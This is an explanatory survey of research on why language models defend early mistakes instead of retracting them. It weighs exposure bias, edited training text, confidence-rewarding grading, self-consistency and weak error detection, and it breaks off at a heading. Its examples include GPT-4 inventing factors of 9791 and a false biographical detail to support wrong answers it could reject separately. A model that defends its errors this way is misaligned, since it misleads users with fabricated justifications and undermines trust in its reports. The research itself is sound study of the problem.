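# Why language models defend early errors instead of retracting them: the competing explanations

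## What it means for a model to defend an error, and five proposed causes

Large language models write an answer one small piece at a time and cannot erase what they have written. When an early piece is wrong, the model often continues as if it were right. Sometimes it makes up evidence for the mistake that it will label as false if asked about it in a new conversation. Researchers have proposed several explanations, which attribute the problem to the text that models learn from, how developers reward them, or what a model can detect about its own output. Each explanation would call for a different fix.

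*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) gives an example. The researchers asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, whether 9791 is prime. GPT-4 answered no and offered the factorisation 13 × 751. But 9791 is prime, and 13 × 751 is 9763. In a new session, the researchers asked whether 9791 is divisible by 13, and then whether it is divisible by 751. GPT-4 answered no both times, contradicting its earlier factorisation.

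### The 2023 experiment

Zhang and colleagues wrote three sets of 500 yes/no questions. The first asked whether a number is prime, using randomly chosen primes between 1,000 and 20,000. The second asked whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, for pairs where no senator had. Each question in the third listed twelve one-way flights and asked whether a traveller could get from one city to another, when no route existed. The right answer was always yes for the primes and always no for the senators and flights. The researchers chose these questions so that a model that answered wrongly would have to back its answer with something checkable, such as a pair of factors, a senator's name or a flight that is not on the list.

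The order of the answer matters because the models often gave an answer before doing any of the work needed to reach it. English speakers usually say yes or no first and explain afterwards, and the models did the same. GPT-4 opened with "Yes" or "No" 95.67% of the time and ChatGPT 98.40%. These questions need several steps of working, and theoretical results suggest that a transformer (the network design behind these models) cannot solve large enough cases in the single step that produces the first word. ChatGPT got about 60% of the questions wrong and GPT-4 about 83%, and every wrong answer came with a justification.

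The researchers then took the false claim from each justification and asked the same model about it in a new session. ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87%. These are averages over the three sets, and the results varied widely. ChatGPT rejected 96.6% of its invented flights but only 36.9% of its invented factors, so ignorance is enough to explain most of its false factorisations. The test with primes is also weak because a prime has no factors to find. The right reply to the check was always "no", so a model biased towards "no" would seem to know more than it did. ChatGPT's low score shows that it had no general habit of answering "no", but GPT-4 rejected 92.5% of its invented factors and may have had that habit.

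Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question, so that the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, cut the error rate to about 9% for ChatGPT and 4% for GPT-4. GPT-4 still gave 58 wrong answers across the three sets, and 55 of them relied on a claim that it rejected when asked separately.

This was the first demonstration of the effect, but OpenAI has since replaced both models, so the percentages are no guide to current systems. Zhang and colleagues also had no access to the models' probabilities and could not retrain them, so they could show the behaviour but only guess at its cause.

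### How a model comes to write an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token, written p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁). A program picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This picking is called sampling. In its simplest form, greedy decoding, the program always takes the likeliest token; a setting called temperature makes less likely tokens more common. (Zhang and colleagues tried higher temperatures, and the errors stayed.)

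A language model predicts each token from its context, which contains the user's question and the answer the model has written so far. Apart from markers that show whose turn is whose, the model processes both in the same way. A wrong "No" at the start of an answer therefore influences every later token, and the model can retract it only by writing more.

Developers build these systems in two stages. In the first, pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token of a very large body of text, most of it written by people. The result is called a base model. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that a base model will produce some false statements even if its training text contains none. The clearest case is arbitrary facts, such as birthdays. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should be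 expected to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. This explains the first error in an answer, but not what the model writes after it.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It usually starts with fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, then moves to training on rewards, in which the model writes its own answers and learns to favour those that score well. The score may come from a check against a known solution or from a reward model, a second model trained on people's preferences to grade answers. A reasoning model is one whose training leads it to write a long working-out before its final answer. Such models often take back their own steps, with phrases like "Wait, no". Yang and Jia (2025) mention this habit in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* when they explain why they studied models that answer at once instead of reasoning models.

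### Four behaviours that studies often merge

A model retracts a claim when it says, unprompted and in the same response, that what it has just written is wrong, whether or not it supplies the right answer. Yang and Jia measured how often this happens in three open models with seven or eight billion parameters. They collected wrong answers to requests such as "Name a politician who was born in New York City", kept only those that the model contradicted when questioned separately, and let the model continue its response after each wrong answer. The models retracted between 1.5% and 26% of these answers, depending on the model and the question set.

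A model can fail to retract an error in several ways, and some of them have little to do with defending it, so the remaining cases are not necessarily examples of stubbornness.

A model may leave an error uncorrected without defending it, simply by stopping. In an example from *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025), a model whose response to "1 + 1" already reads "The answer is 3" ends its turn there without arguing for the 3. Yang and Jia found that Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta, stopped right after the answer in 74% of cases on one of their two question sets, while Qwen2.5 7B, from Alibaba, did so in 0.3%. When they added the word "is" after the answer to make Llama continue, its retraction rate on that set rose from 26% to 57%. On the other set it hardly changed (15% before, 14% after). So a good part of Llama's apparent reluctance to retract on the first set came from stopping after the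 answer, which a study that counts only retractions would have missed.

A model defends an error when it follows a false statement with claims that support it. The factorisation of 9791 is one case. Another is a senator question to which GPT-4 answered "Yes", claiming that John P. Hale of New Hampshire had attended the University of Pennsylvania. It correctly said that Hale graduated from Bowdoin College, but added that he had then attended Pennsylvania's law school. When asked separately for Hale's alma mater, GPT-4 named only Bowdoin, so it mentioned the law school only where that supported its earlier "Yes".

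A model can also make further errors that do nothing to support the first. For example, a wrong intermediate sum can make the rest of a calculation wrong. In a long task, earlier errors in the context can also make later ones more likely, which researchers call self-conditioning. These errors have been confused with defence because the word "snowballing" is used for both. Zhang and colleagues reserve it for false claims that the model can reject when asked about them separately, whereas *Stream of Search (SoS)* (Gandhi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) uses it for any mistake that compounds over later steps.

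In the fourth behaviour, a user says that the answer is wrong and the model refuses to concede. *Physics of Language Models* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes GPT-4o holding to a faulty solution even after the message "I am very sure you made a mistake in Line 1". *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) stud, more systematically, such exchanges on short factual questions. Of 81 answers from Qwen2.5 7B that were still wrong after one request to answer again, further requests corrected two. Supplying the correct answer corrected between 75% and 95%, depending on the wording, and starting a fresh chat corrected none. A fresh chat removes the earlier answer from the context, so the model has nothing to defend, and these errors therefore look like gaps in knowledge. Any study that looked only at the dialogue would count them as refusals to concede.

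Models also fail in the opposite way, giving up correct answers when challenged. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) use replies such as "Are you sure?" and "You are wrong!" to distinguish justified changes of answer from unjustified ones, and find that some models abandon correct answers while others resist. *Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals* (2026) scores stubbornness and deference to the user separately. GPT-5 was the only model tested to score low on both, with one exception on stubbornness. A model may well defend a mistake throughout its own answer and then drop it as soon as the user seems displeased, so evidence about challenges from users is poor evidence about retraction.

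### Five proposed causes

Ye and colleagues give the clearest version of the explanation from edited text. A writer who spots a mistake in an article deletes it, so the published text shows neither the mistake nor the correction. Pretraining text would then contain very few false sentences followed immediately by their correction, and a model trained to imitate it would have few examples of retraction to learn from. Gandhi and colleagues make a similar point about problem solving, arguing that most training text records the outcome of a decision but not the mistakes made along the way. Tsui extends the idea to post-training, where the people who write example answers also leave out their mistakes. Ye and colleagues offer the explanation as a conjecture. It is plausible, but testing it requires counting how often such corrections appear in pretraining text.

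Exposure bias is the mismatch between pretraining, when a model always continues text that others wrote, and use, when it continues its own text, including its errors. The training text may never have contained errors of that kind in that position. Zhang and colleagues considered this mismatch the likely source of snowballing. The explanation overlaps with the one that says editing removes retractions from published text, but it would still apply if writers left all their retractions in, because the mistakes in the training text would still be theirs and not the model's.

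The third proposed cause is rewards for confident answers. Kalai and colleagues point out that most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right therefore earns p points on average, so a model that developers tune to do well on such tests learns to guess. But a grader that looks only at the final answer gives full marks to a response that makes a mistake, retracts it and ends up right. It penalises a retraction only when the response then declines to answer. Rewards would discourage retraction in general only if graders also marked down visible corrections, and Tsui argues that human preferences do favour polished responses over ones that contain them.

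Zhang and colleagues' main hypothesis was a pressure toward self-consistency. Models learn to write continuations that fit the context, and once the context contains "No", an explanation of why the number is prime no longer fits. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, found an effect that depended on whose answer the model was shown. They asked Google's Gemma 3 12B two-option questions about the latitude of cities and then let it reconsider, usually with advice that they attributed to another model. It changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its earlier answer and 32.5% of the time when that answer was hidden. The difference disappeared when they told it that the visible answer came from a different model. Self-consistency can therefore refer to two hypotheses, a pressure to write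 coherent text, which should apply whoever wrote the earlier answer, and a pressure to stick with one's own choice, which should apply only when the answer is presented as the model's own.

Last, the model may fail to retract its errors because it has difficulty detecting them. Zhang and colleagues' results rule this out as a complete explanation for the two models they tested. But answering "Is 9791 divisible by 13?" in a new session is easier than noticing, halfway through a sentence, that the sentence is false. Yang and Jia trained probes, simple classifiers that read a property such as "this answer is true" from a model's internal activations. While the model was answering, the probes separated its right answers from its wrong ones poorly, even though the model could reject the wrong ones when questioned separately. Ye and colleagues got a better result with small models that they trained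 on synthetic arithmetic problems. Their probe could flag about 60% of mistaken steps immediately after the model had named the quantity it was about to compute. So models can detect some of their errors, and how many depends on when detection is measured.

### What each cause predicts

All five explanations predict that models will often fail to retract errors, but they differ on four questions that experiments can address. In the table, "training on its own output" means training in which the model writes the answers it learns from, as in training on rewards.

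| Cause | Does the failure exist before post-training? | Does it depend on who made the error? | Does it disappear when the model is trained on its own output? | Can the error be read from the model's internal state? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited text | Yes, though clean example answers may add to it | Yes: authors correct other people in print more than themselves | Only if that output includes retractions that the training favours | Often, since a model may register an error and lack the habit of saying so |
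| Exposure bias | Yes | Yes for errors the model really made; no for a mere change of label | Yes | No clear prediction |
| Rewards for confident answers | No, or much more weakly | Probably: graders score the model's answers, not the user's | No; it changes when the grading changes | Yes |
| Pressure toward self-consistency | Yes if the pressure is towards coherent text; unclear if it is towards the model's own choice | No for coherent text; yes for the model's own choice | Not unless the training favours breaking with earlier text | Unclear, since seeing its earlier answer may itself raise the model's confidence |
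| Difficulty detecting errors | Yes | No: the same error is equally hard to spot anywhere | Only if the training also teaches detection | No, or only weakly |

These entries are inferences from each explanation, and some are firmer than others. The firmest is that exposure bias should fade once a model has practised on its own mistakes, because this follows from the definition. The column on who made the error covers two kinds of comparison. Experimenters can compare a planted error, which they insert into the text the model must continue, with an own error, which the model produced itself. Or they can keep the wording fixed and move it from the model's turn to the user's. Exposure bias predicts a difference in the first comparison and none in the second. Edited text and a commitment to one's own choice both predict a difference in the second, so a large effect there would not distinguish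 between them.

The last column separates failing to detect an error from detecting it but not reporting it. If a probe finds no trace of the error while the model is writing, better rewards or more examples of retraction will not help much until detection improves. If it finds a clear trace, difficulty of detection is ruled out as the main cause, and the remaining explanations give different reasons why the model's text does not acknowledge the error.

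The five causes are not mutually exclusive. Zhang and colleagues drew on three of them in a single paper. They blamed consistency, called exposure bias the likely origin, and suggested fine-tuning on wrong solutions followed by "Sorry, that was incorrect", which only makes sense if models see too few retractions. Tsui divides the failure into parts that can vary separately: whether the model knows enough to fix the error, whether the error is in the model's own turn, and whether a correction marker such as "Wait" prompts it to recheck. A model could easily see few retractions in pretraining, become even less likely to retract under graders who like clean answers, and still miss half of its errors. How much each cause contributes is unsettled, and may differ between a base model, a chat assistant that answers at once and a reasoning model.

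## Arguments from how models are trained to predict text

During pretraining, a model only continues text that somebody else wrote, and most of that text is finished work. Several researchers have argued from this fact alone, without testing retraction, that a model should cope badly with its own mistakes. Their arguments differ on whether the rest of the answer might drift, getting worse in no particular direction, or the model might defend the mistake with claims that support it. An argument that predicts only drift doesn't explain why GPT-4 invented factors of 9791.

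### How errors could compound

The formal treatment of exposure bias comes from robotics and game playing. In imitation learning, a program learns a task from recordings of an expert, such as a person driving a car. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains the program to predict what the expert did in each recorded situation. A good driver rarely leaves the road, so the recordings contain few examples of how to get back onto it. After a small mistake, the program is in a situation the recordings do not cover, so it is more likely to make another.

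Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) show in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* how errors can compound when a program learns by imitating an expert. Suppose a task has T steps, and the program errs with probability ε at each step while it is in situations the expert also met. The chance that it has erred at least once by step t is at most tε. In the worst case, every step after the first error is also wrong. Adding up tε over all the steps then gives roughly T²ε/2 wrong steps, which is within their stated bound of T²ε. They also cite problems in which the number of mistakes does grow with the square of T. A program that returned to the expert's path immediately after each error would make only about Tε mistakes.

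*Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) applies this analysis to language models. The situation is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the expert is whoever wrote the training text. Pretraining is then a form of behaviour cloning, because the model learns to predict each token from the human author's own preceding words. The same limits apply, so the total excess error over T tokens lies between Tε and T²ε.

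For 100 steps and a 1% error rate, those limits are 1 and 100, too wide a range to be informative. Where a model falls within it depends on how often the model recovers. In an example with invented rates, a model has a 1% chance of going off track at each step. If it never recovers, its chance of still being on track at step t is 0.99ᵗ, and it spends an average of about 37 of the first 100 steps off track. If it instead has a 25% chance of recovering at each off-track step, departures and returns eventually balance, and the long-run share of steps off track is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.25), or about 4%.

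| Chance of recovery at each step | Expected steps off track in 100 | Expected steps off track in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37 | 901 |
| 1% | 29 | 476 |
| 5% | 14 | 164 |
| 25% | 4 | 38 |

Without recovery, the share of errors in an answer grows with its length. With a recovery rate of 25%, the share stays near 4% however long the answer gets. The theory doesn't specify the recovery rate. A model can recover by retracting a mistake or by ignoring it, as when it gives a wrong date and never uses it again.

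Ross and colleagues show how the ability to recover from mistakes changes the limit. If the program errs with probability ε in the situations it actually reaches, its total loss over T steps exceeds the expert's by at most uTε, where u is the most that a single wrong move can add to the loss if the expert takes over straight afterwards. The growth is therefore linear when the expert can repair a mistake in a few steps. For text, u should usually be small, since a writer can withdraw a false sentence by adding another. But a language model lacks examples of writers doing this from the positions that the model gets itself into. Ross and colleagues' method, DAgger, supplies such examples. The program acts, the expert marks what they would have done in each situation it reached, and the program trains on the enlarged collection. DAgger beat earlier methods at steering in a racing game and at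 playing Super Mario Bros. The equivalent for a language model would be to have a person take over the model's own flawed answers and write what should come next, which would sometimes be a retraction.

### The dispute over how large the effect is

T²ε is a worst case, and researchers disagree about how close real models come to it. *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) tested this by training models on Wikipedia articles and having them continue either genuine article text or text the model had written itself. If exposure bias were serious, the continuations of genuine text should have been much better, and the gap should have widened as the context got longer. Automatic scores differed by only about 1%. Human raters scored the continuations of genuine text about 1% higher for quality and 3% higher for fitting the context. The gap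 was no wider with 60 tokens of context than with 20. Even when the researchers shuffled the words of the context, the model's output returned to readable prose, an effect they called self-recovery.

Recovery in this sense is about style. In one of He and colleagues' examples, a model continuing its own text about Air Vice Marshal Frank Headlam wrote that he flew Japanese Zero fighters "in large numbers" in the weeks after the war. The sentence is fluent, but their measures did not check whether it was true. They also acknowledge that a model that ignored its context altogether would easily pass their test. Such a model would neither defend nor retract an error.

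Arora and colleagues found the opposite with the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They let it write up to 512 tokens and compared its predictions with those of a version fine-tuned on Wikipedia, which they treated as ideal. Accumulated error grew almost as fast as the square of the text's length. Greedy decoding led to 61% more error than the model would have made without accumulation, ordinary sampling to 39% more, and sampling at a raised temperature to 25% more. The greedy output also became repetitive, with one completion repeating the same sentence about a naval blockade until it reached the length limit.

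The two results conflict less than they seem to. He and colleagues mostly sampled at random and looked at short texts, whereas Arora and colleagues looked at longer texts and found the most damage under greedy decoding. Both worked with small models that are now very old, and an "ideal writer" that is itself a version of GPT-2 is a weak standard. Raising the temperature reduced the excess error in GPT-2 but did not remove the errors in Zhang and colleagues' experiment on snowballing. This suggests that defending an error is a separate problem from producing text that loops and drifts, though the models and tasks differ too much for a firm conclusion.

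A decline in quality over the course of an output can have causes other than compounding errors. In *Beyond Error Propagation in Neural Machine Translation*, Wu, Tan and colleagues (2018) trained translation models to write each sentence backwards, from the last word to the first. If compounding were the main problem, the beginning of the sentence should have been the worse half, because these models wrote it last. It was still the better half in translations into English, German and Chinese, while in Japanese the end was better whichever direction the model wrote. Wu and colleagues attribute much of the pattern to grammar, which makes one half of a sentence easier to predict than the other. Errors did still propagate, since supplying the correct preceding words usually improved the half written later more than the half written first.

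A simpler version of the compounding argument assumes that each token has an independent chance e of being wrong, so the chance that all n tokens are correct is (1 − e)ⁿ. With e at 1%, that is 37% for 100 tokens and practically zero for 1,000. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, object that only about 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context and that the rest become easier to predict as the text grows. The formula also doesn't account for recovery from an error. And it treats errors as independent, whereas when a model defends an error, one mistake leads to the next.

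More recent theory narrows down when errors should compound. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved that next-token prediction need not make errors grow quadratically with length. Their result assumes that the model can represent the source of its training text exactly and is trained with the standard loss, which penalises it more the less probability it gave to the actual next token. If the task also has a bounded total score, such as one point for a right answer, performance need not fall with length at all. They expect that the compounding seen in practice comes from imperfect fitting.

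In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) studied models that cannot represent the source of their training text, as is realistic for a finite model trained on the whole internet. Even if a good approximation is available, next-token prediction can produce a model whose error, relative to that approximation, grows in proportion to the length of the text. They also proved that no other objective that sums a loss over tokens can avoid this in general.

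The effect is measurable in current models too. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) examined Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small Alibaba model, after training it as a "student" to imitate the output of larger "teacher" models. As the text got longer, the student's predictions on its own output diverged further from its predictions on the teacher's output. The teacher's predictions showed the same growing divergence when it was given the student's text. The teacher had not written that text, so at least part of the problem comes from unfamiliar text in general.

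These results all concern distance from the training text, which is not the same as falsehood. If Foster and colleagues' conditions held and the fit were perfect, the model would write text just like its training text, and it would rarely retract a false statement if writers there rarely do. Exposure bias also fits the best-known cases of defence badly. "No" is an ordinary way to begin an answer about whether a number is prime, and the training text presumably contains many such answers. A model continuing unfamiliar text might repeat itself or wander off the subject, as GPT-2 did, but there is no particular reason why it should produce the pair of factors that a "No" requires. Exposure bias can explain drift and why a model has not learned to recover, but it needs something more to explain defence.

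### Writers who delete their mistakes

The explanation from edited text gives one reason why models would rarely recover from errors. Ye and colleagues distinguish the question of why a model makes a mistake it can correct afterwards from the question of why it doesn't correct the mistake at once. Earlier researchers had mostly addressed why models err, and often answered that the training text differs from the text a model encounters in use. Ye and colleagues found much less work on the failure to correct at once, and offered their conjecture about deleted mistakes as an explanation.

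A model can learn to recover from errors only through recoveries that remain visible in the text. In the worked example, it therefore learns from a recovery rate close to zero, even if the writers often recovered from their errors.

This makes the explanation from edited text partly a special case of exposure bias, since editing is one reason the training text contains so little that resembles the model's own flawed output. Another reason is that models make mistakes people don't, such as writing that 9791 is 13 × 751. If editing is the main reason, adding text in which people correct their own mistakes should help, but if the main reason is that models' mistakes are unlike people's, the added text has to contain corrections of the model's own errors.

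Editing also removes only the mistakes that the writer noticed, a consequence that Ye and colleagues do not discuss. Suppose a writer makes 100 mistakes in a draft, notices 60, and deletes them. The published text still contains the other 40, and after each one the writer carried on as if it were true, often adding reasons. If the writer had left everything in and written out the corrections, 60 of the 100 mistakes would have been followed by a retraction. In the published version, none of the 40 are. A model trained on it would learn to follow a false statement with support, just as it would a true one.

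Editing can therefore account for some active defence as well as for missing retractions. But the comparison with people is limited, because the author in this example believes the 40 false statements, while GPT-4 rejected most of its own false claims when Zhang and colleagues asked about them separately. On this explanation, a model would have to reproduce the form of a supporting argument while being able to recognise its content as false.

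Post-training can extend the pattern. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) points out that fine-tuning treats every example answer as an expert's work, which implies that all the preceding steps are right. This training gives a model thousands of examples of a correct step following another correct step, but hardly any of what an expert would do after a wrong one. Adding such examples might also teach the model to make the mistakes, a concern that Ye and colleagues raised and tested experimentally.

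### When a model takes its own words as evidence

Another argument explains defence more directly, by how models draw inferences from text. Someone who knows nothing about a field of physics can read a physicist's remark that a certain method is standard and infer that the method exists, works reasonably well and is probably used in other papers. A model can make the same kind of inference to predict the next sentence. This helps during pretraining, because the text comes from outside the model and often contains facts it has not learned. But when the model is writing, a fact it has not learned is one it has made up. If it keeps drawing inferences in the same way, it will treat its own invention as information about the world.

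Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this self-delusion and demonstrate it with two boxes. One box contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records leave out what the expert knew beforehand. When the model watches the expert open box 1, it can correctly infer that the prize is there:

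P(prize in box 1 | expert opens box 1) = 1

Now the model takes the expert's place. It has no information about where the prize is, so it picks a box at random and then applies the same rule to its own choice. It predicts with certainty that the box it picked holds the prize, although the true chance is still one half.

The model's mistake is to treat something it did as something it observed. The expert's choice carried information because the expert's knowledge caused it. Nothing of the kind caused the model's choice. Statisticians write do(x) for an action taken without regard to its usual causes, and the right calculation is

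P(prize in box 1 | do(open box 1)) = P(prize in box 1) = 1/2

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) applies this to language models. Suppose a user asks about a research paper, and the model guesses that "Maxwell" wrote it because it does not know the author. The context now contains a statement that Maxwell is the author. In the training text, people who write such a sentence have usually looked at the paper, so the sentence is good evidence of who wrote it, and the model treats it as good evidence here too.

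Some invented numbers show how strong the effect can be. Say the model considers ten names equally likely, so Maxwell has a 10% chance. It then reads its own sentence as if it came from a source that names the right author 98% of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly over the other names. By Bayes' rule, the probability that Maxwell wrote the paper becomes

(0.1 × 0.98) / (0.1 × 0.98 + 0.9 × 0.02/9) = 0.98

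The model has only picked a name. If it treated the sentence as coming from a source that is right 60% of the time, its probability that the name is correct would rise to 60%.

This mechanism explains defence as well as drift. A guess that Maxwell wrote the paper implies that he has an employer, co-authors and earlier work, and the model will supply them when the answer calls for them. Likewise, a claim that 9791 is not prime implies that it has factors. The argument therefore makes one of the five proposed causes, the pressure to write coherent text, more specific. It also differs from exposure bias. Douglas and colleagues stress that the problem does not come from predicting the training text badly, so a larger model and more text of the same kind would not remove it. A model that met all of Foster and colleagues' conditions would still treat its guess about Maxwell as evidence.

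### Why post-training could make it worse

Post-training pushes a model towards good answers, so the model in effect continues a document written by an expert on whatever the user has asked about. As the Maxwell example shows, the more reliable the apparent author, the more confident the model will be in what it has made up. A retraction also becomes less likely, because an ideal expert would have known the answer and had nothing to retract.

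Developers could train against this, but the examples are hard to produce. An annotator who knows the truth can write a correct answer, but must also know what the model knows to write an answer in which the model rightly admits ignorance.

The effect on retraction can be put in numbers too, again invented. Suppose that the training text has two kinds of author. Edited experts get 2% of their statements wrong and retract 0.1% of their errors. Live speakers, such as people in conversation, get 10% wrong and retract 30% of their errors. A base model starts an answer with 80% of its weight on the expert and 20% on the live speaker. When an error appears, the chance that a retraction follows is

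(0.80 × 0.02 × 0.001 + 0.20 × 0.10 × 0.30) / (0.80 × 0.02 + 0.20 × 0.10) ≈ 17%

If post-training moves the weight on the expert to 99%, the same calculation gives about 1.5%. The model can still retract errors, since its live speakers still retract 30% of theirs, but it has become much less likely to write like one of them.

The example also shows a weakness in the argument. Live speakers make more errors, so an error is itself evidence that the author is a live speaker. In the 80% case, a single error raises the weight on the live speaker from 20% to 56%. A model that recognised its own mistakes should therefore sound less like an expert and retract more as they accumulated. This would not happen if the weight on the expert started very close to 100%, or if the model missed the error, in which case difficulty in detecting errors would explain much of the failure to retract. The example also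 omits people who are often wrong and never admit it. If the training text contains enough of them, an error could make the model continue as they would, confidently and without retracting.

"Expert" could mean two things here. The first is that post-training steers the model towards good text, which contains few corrections. This is largely the argument from edited text again, with post-training increasing the influence of the edited part. The second is that post-training steers the model towards writing like people who avoid admitting mistakes because their standing depends on appearing competent. This would predict a stronger reluctance to retract, but it is hard to see why training for good answers would favour authors who are anxious about their status. The first interpretation needs fewer assumptions.

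Douglas and colleagues describe a related effect that might make a model less likely to start a retraction. In their example, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, while starting with a heart wins half the time whatever comes next. A model is trained on the games of players who choose at random. Most of the winners in its training data started with a heart, because most players who started with a diamond chose a heart later and lost. When asked to play like a winner, the model therefore starts with a heart two times out of three, even though it would have followed a diamond with two more. Douglas and colleagues do not apply this result to retraction, but retraction could work in a similar way. If "I was wrong" mostly appears in poor answers, a model trained to write good ones might avoid the phrase even when it could have gone on to give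 the right answer.

### How far the argument reaches

The argument works best for guesses. Ortega and colleagues note that self-delusion disappears when the model can see the fact that the expert relied on. If the boxes were transparent, the model could infer nothing new from its own choice. Likewise, if a model has learned who wrote a paper, having written the name "Maxwell" should not change its answer. Yet many defended errors involve claims that the model can reject in a separate conversation. The prime number errors fit the argument fairly well, because the model has to write "Yes" or "No" before doing any working, so its first word is a guess. The invented factors fit less well. If GPT-4 could tell that 13 does not divide 9791, that should have made it less likely to write 13 × 751. Either the inference from "No" outweighed that knowledge, or the model did not use the knowledge while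 writing.

Ortega and colleagues' correction, which treats everything the model writes as its own action, would also be too strong if a developer applied it to whole answers. A model working through a long multiplication should rely on its earlier intermediate results. It needs to give weight to what it has worked out and little or none to what it has guessed, but the text itself doesn't show which is which.

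Reasoning models show that a model can stop to work out something it doesn't know instead of making it up. OpenAI published a sample of the reasoning of o1, its first reasoning model. In it, o1 begins a sentence that needs the degree of a polynomial, which it has not yet worked out. A model imitating a confident textbook would fill in a plausible number, but o1 breaks off and calculates the degree. Many inventions begin at this point, though o1's pause is not a retraction because it had not yet written anything false.

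Douglas and colleagues would expect such a change. They proved that repeatedly retraining a model on its own actions and their results removes self-delusion in the limit, and they saw it decline in small models that played simple games. The kind of reward training that produced o1 also trains a model on its own output. However, exposure bias predicts the same change, so the change in o1 doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. A better test would change only the apparent source of a false sentence. Exposure bias predicts that this would make no difference, but if a model weighs statements by how reliable their author seems, it should build on the sentence more readily when an expert appears to have written it than when a hesitant user does.

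## How often training text shows someone retracting a mistake

To test Ye and colleagues' conjecture that writers delete their mistakes, researchers would need to count the errors in training text as well as the retractions, because a model learns what usually follows an error. Ten retractions in a collection of text with 20 errors would mean that half the errors are retracted, while the same number in a collection with 2,000 errors would mean that only one in 200 is.

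Nobody appears to have published both numbers for any large body of text. The existing evidence is less direct and comes mostly from mathematics.

### Correction markers in post-training data

Tsui counted how often seven correction markers appear in eight fine-tuning datasets: "Wait", "But", "However", "No", "Hold on", "Alternatively" and "Hmm". The table gives the number of markers per example at the median and at two higher percentiles.

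| Dataset | Median | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| OpenHermes2.5 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Infinity-Instruct-7M | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| UltraFeedback | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Tulu 3 mixture | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| s1K-1.1 | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| Mixture-of-Thoughts | 30 | 147 | 273 |
| OpenThoughts3 | 170 | 253 | 326 |

Mixture-of-Thoughts and OpenThoughts3 consist of long chains of thought from reasoning models, and 99% of their examples contain at least one marker. Tsui argues that this difference explains why ordinary assistants rarely correct a mistake in their own response, even when they correct the same mistake in a user's message.

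The list of markers is too broad. "However" usually introduces a contrast ("However, the museum closes on Mondays"), and "Alternatively" often introduces a second method after the first has solved the problem correctly. A working with 170 markers may therefore contain only a few retractions. The zeros are affected less, because ordinary answers that seldom contain even a "However" can hardly contain many sentences that begin "Wait, that's wrong". The counts for ordinary answers are so low that they presumably cover only markers at the start of a sentence. Ordinary answers could still contain retractions in other words, such as "Sorry, I meant 12", which the list would miss.

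Longer texts also contain more markers. Suppose a typical answer in OpenHermes2.5 is 300 tokens long and a typical reasoning trace in OpenThoughts3 is 12,000, or 40 times as long. The trace's 170 markers would then come to about four per 300 tokens, still twice the 99th percentile for ordinary answers. With these invented lengths, length explains much of the gap but not all of it. A rate per 1,000 tokens would have been a better measure.

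The zero for s1K-1.1 is odd because that dataset pairs 1,000 hard questions with long workings from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that writes "Wait" very often. Tsui may have counted only the short solutions that accompany the workings.

Even a perfect count of retractions in these datasets would be poor evidence about writers who delete their mistakes. Language models wrote most of the answers in OpenHermes2.5 and Infinity-Instruct, so those answers lack retractions because the models didn't write any. Tsui replies that these models had learned from polished human examples, so their answers indirectly reflect the human habit of deleting mistakes. That may be right, but developers use all eight datasets after pretraining, and Ye and colleagues' conjecture is about pretraining text.

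### How often a marker signals a retraction

*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) used a narrower list, including "wait", "mistake", "incorrect" and "recalculat", to search mathematical workings that models had continued. Of 100 matches checked by hand, 94 were genuine self-correction or recalculation, and the rest were phrases such as "let me rewrite". That is a good result for a word list, but some of the recalculations may have confirmed the original figure.

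Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, measured how often reconsidering changes a model's answer. They collected 3,427 workings from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems, and marked every point where the model reached a possible final answer. Over 90% of the passages between consecutive answers left the answer unchanged. Passages that replaced a wrong answer with a right one mostly made up less than 2%. The method misses steps retracted before the first answer, so it underestimates retraction. Still, the results suggest that most of the 170 markers in a typical OpenThoughts3 working do not introduce a retraction.

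These counts also depend heavily on one word. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026), "wait" accounted for 87% of the matches for phrases that signal a reversal. The researchers called their count "a surface measure" and used it only to compare conditions.

A language model that reads for meaning may not be a more reliable judge than a list of words. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compared an automated judge's labels with human labels of how often models revise their work, and the two sets of labels showed opposite trends.

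### Counts in pretraining text

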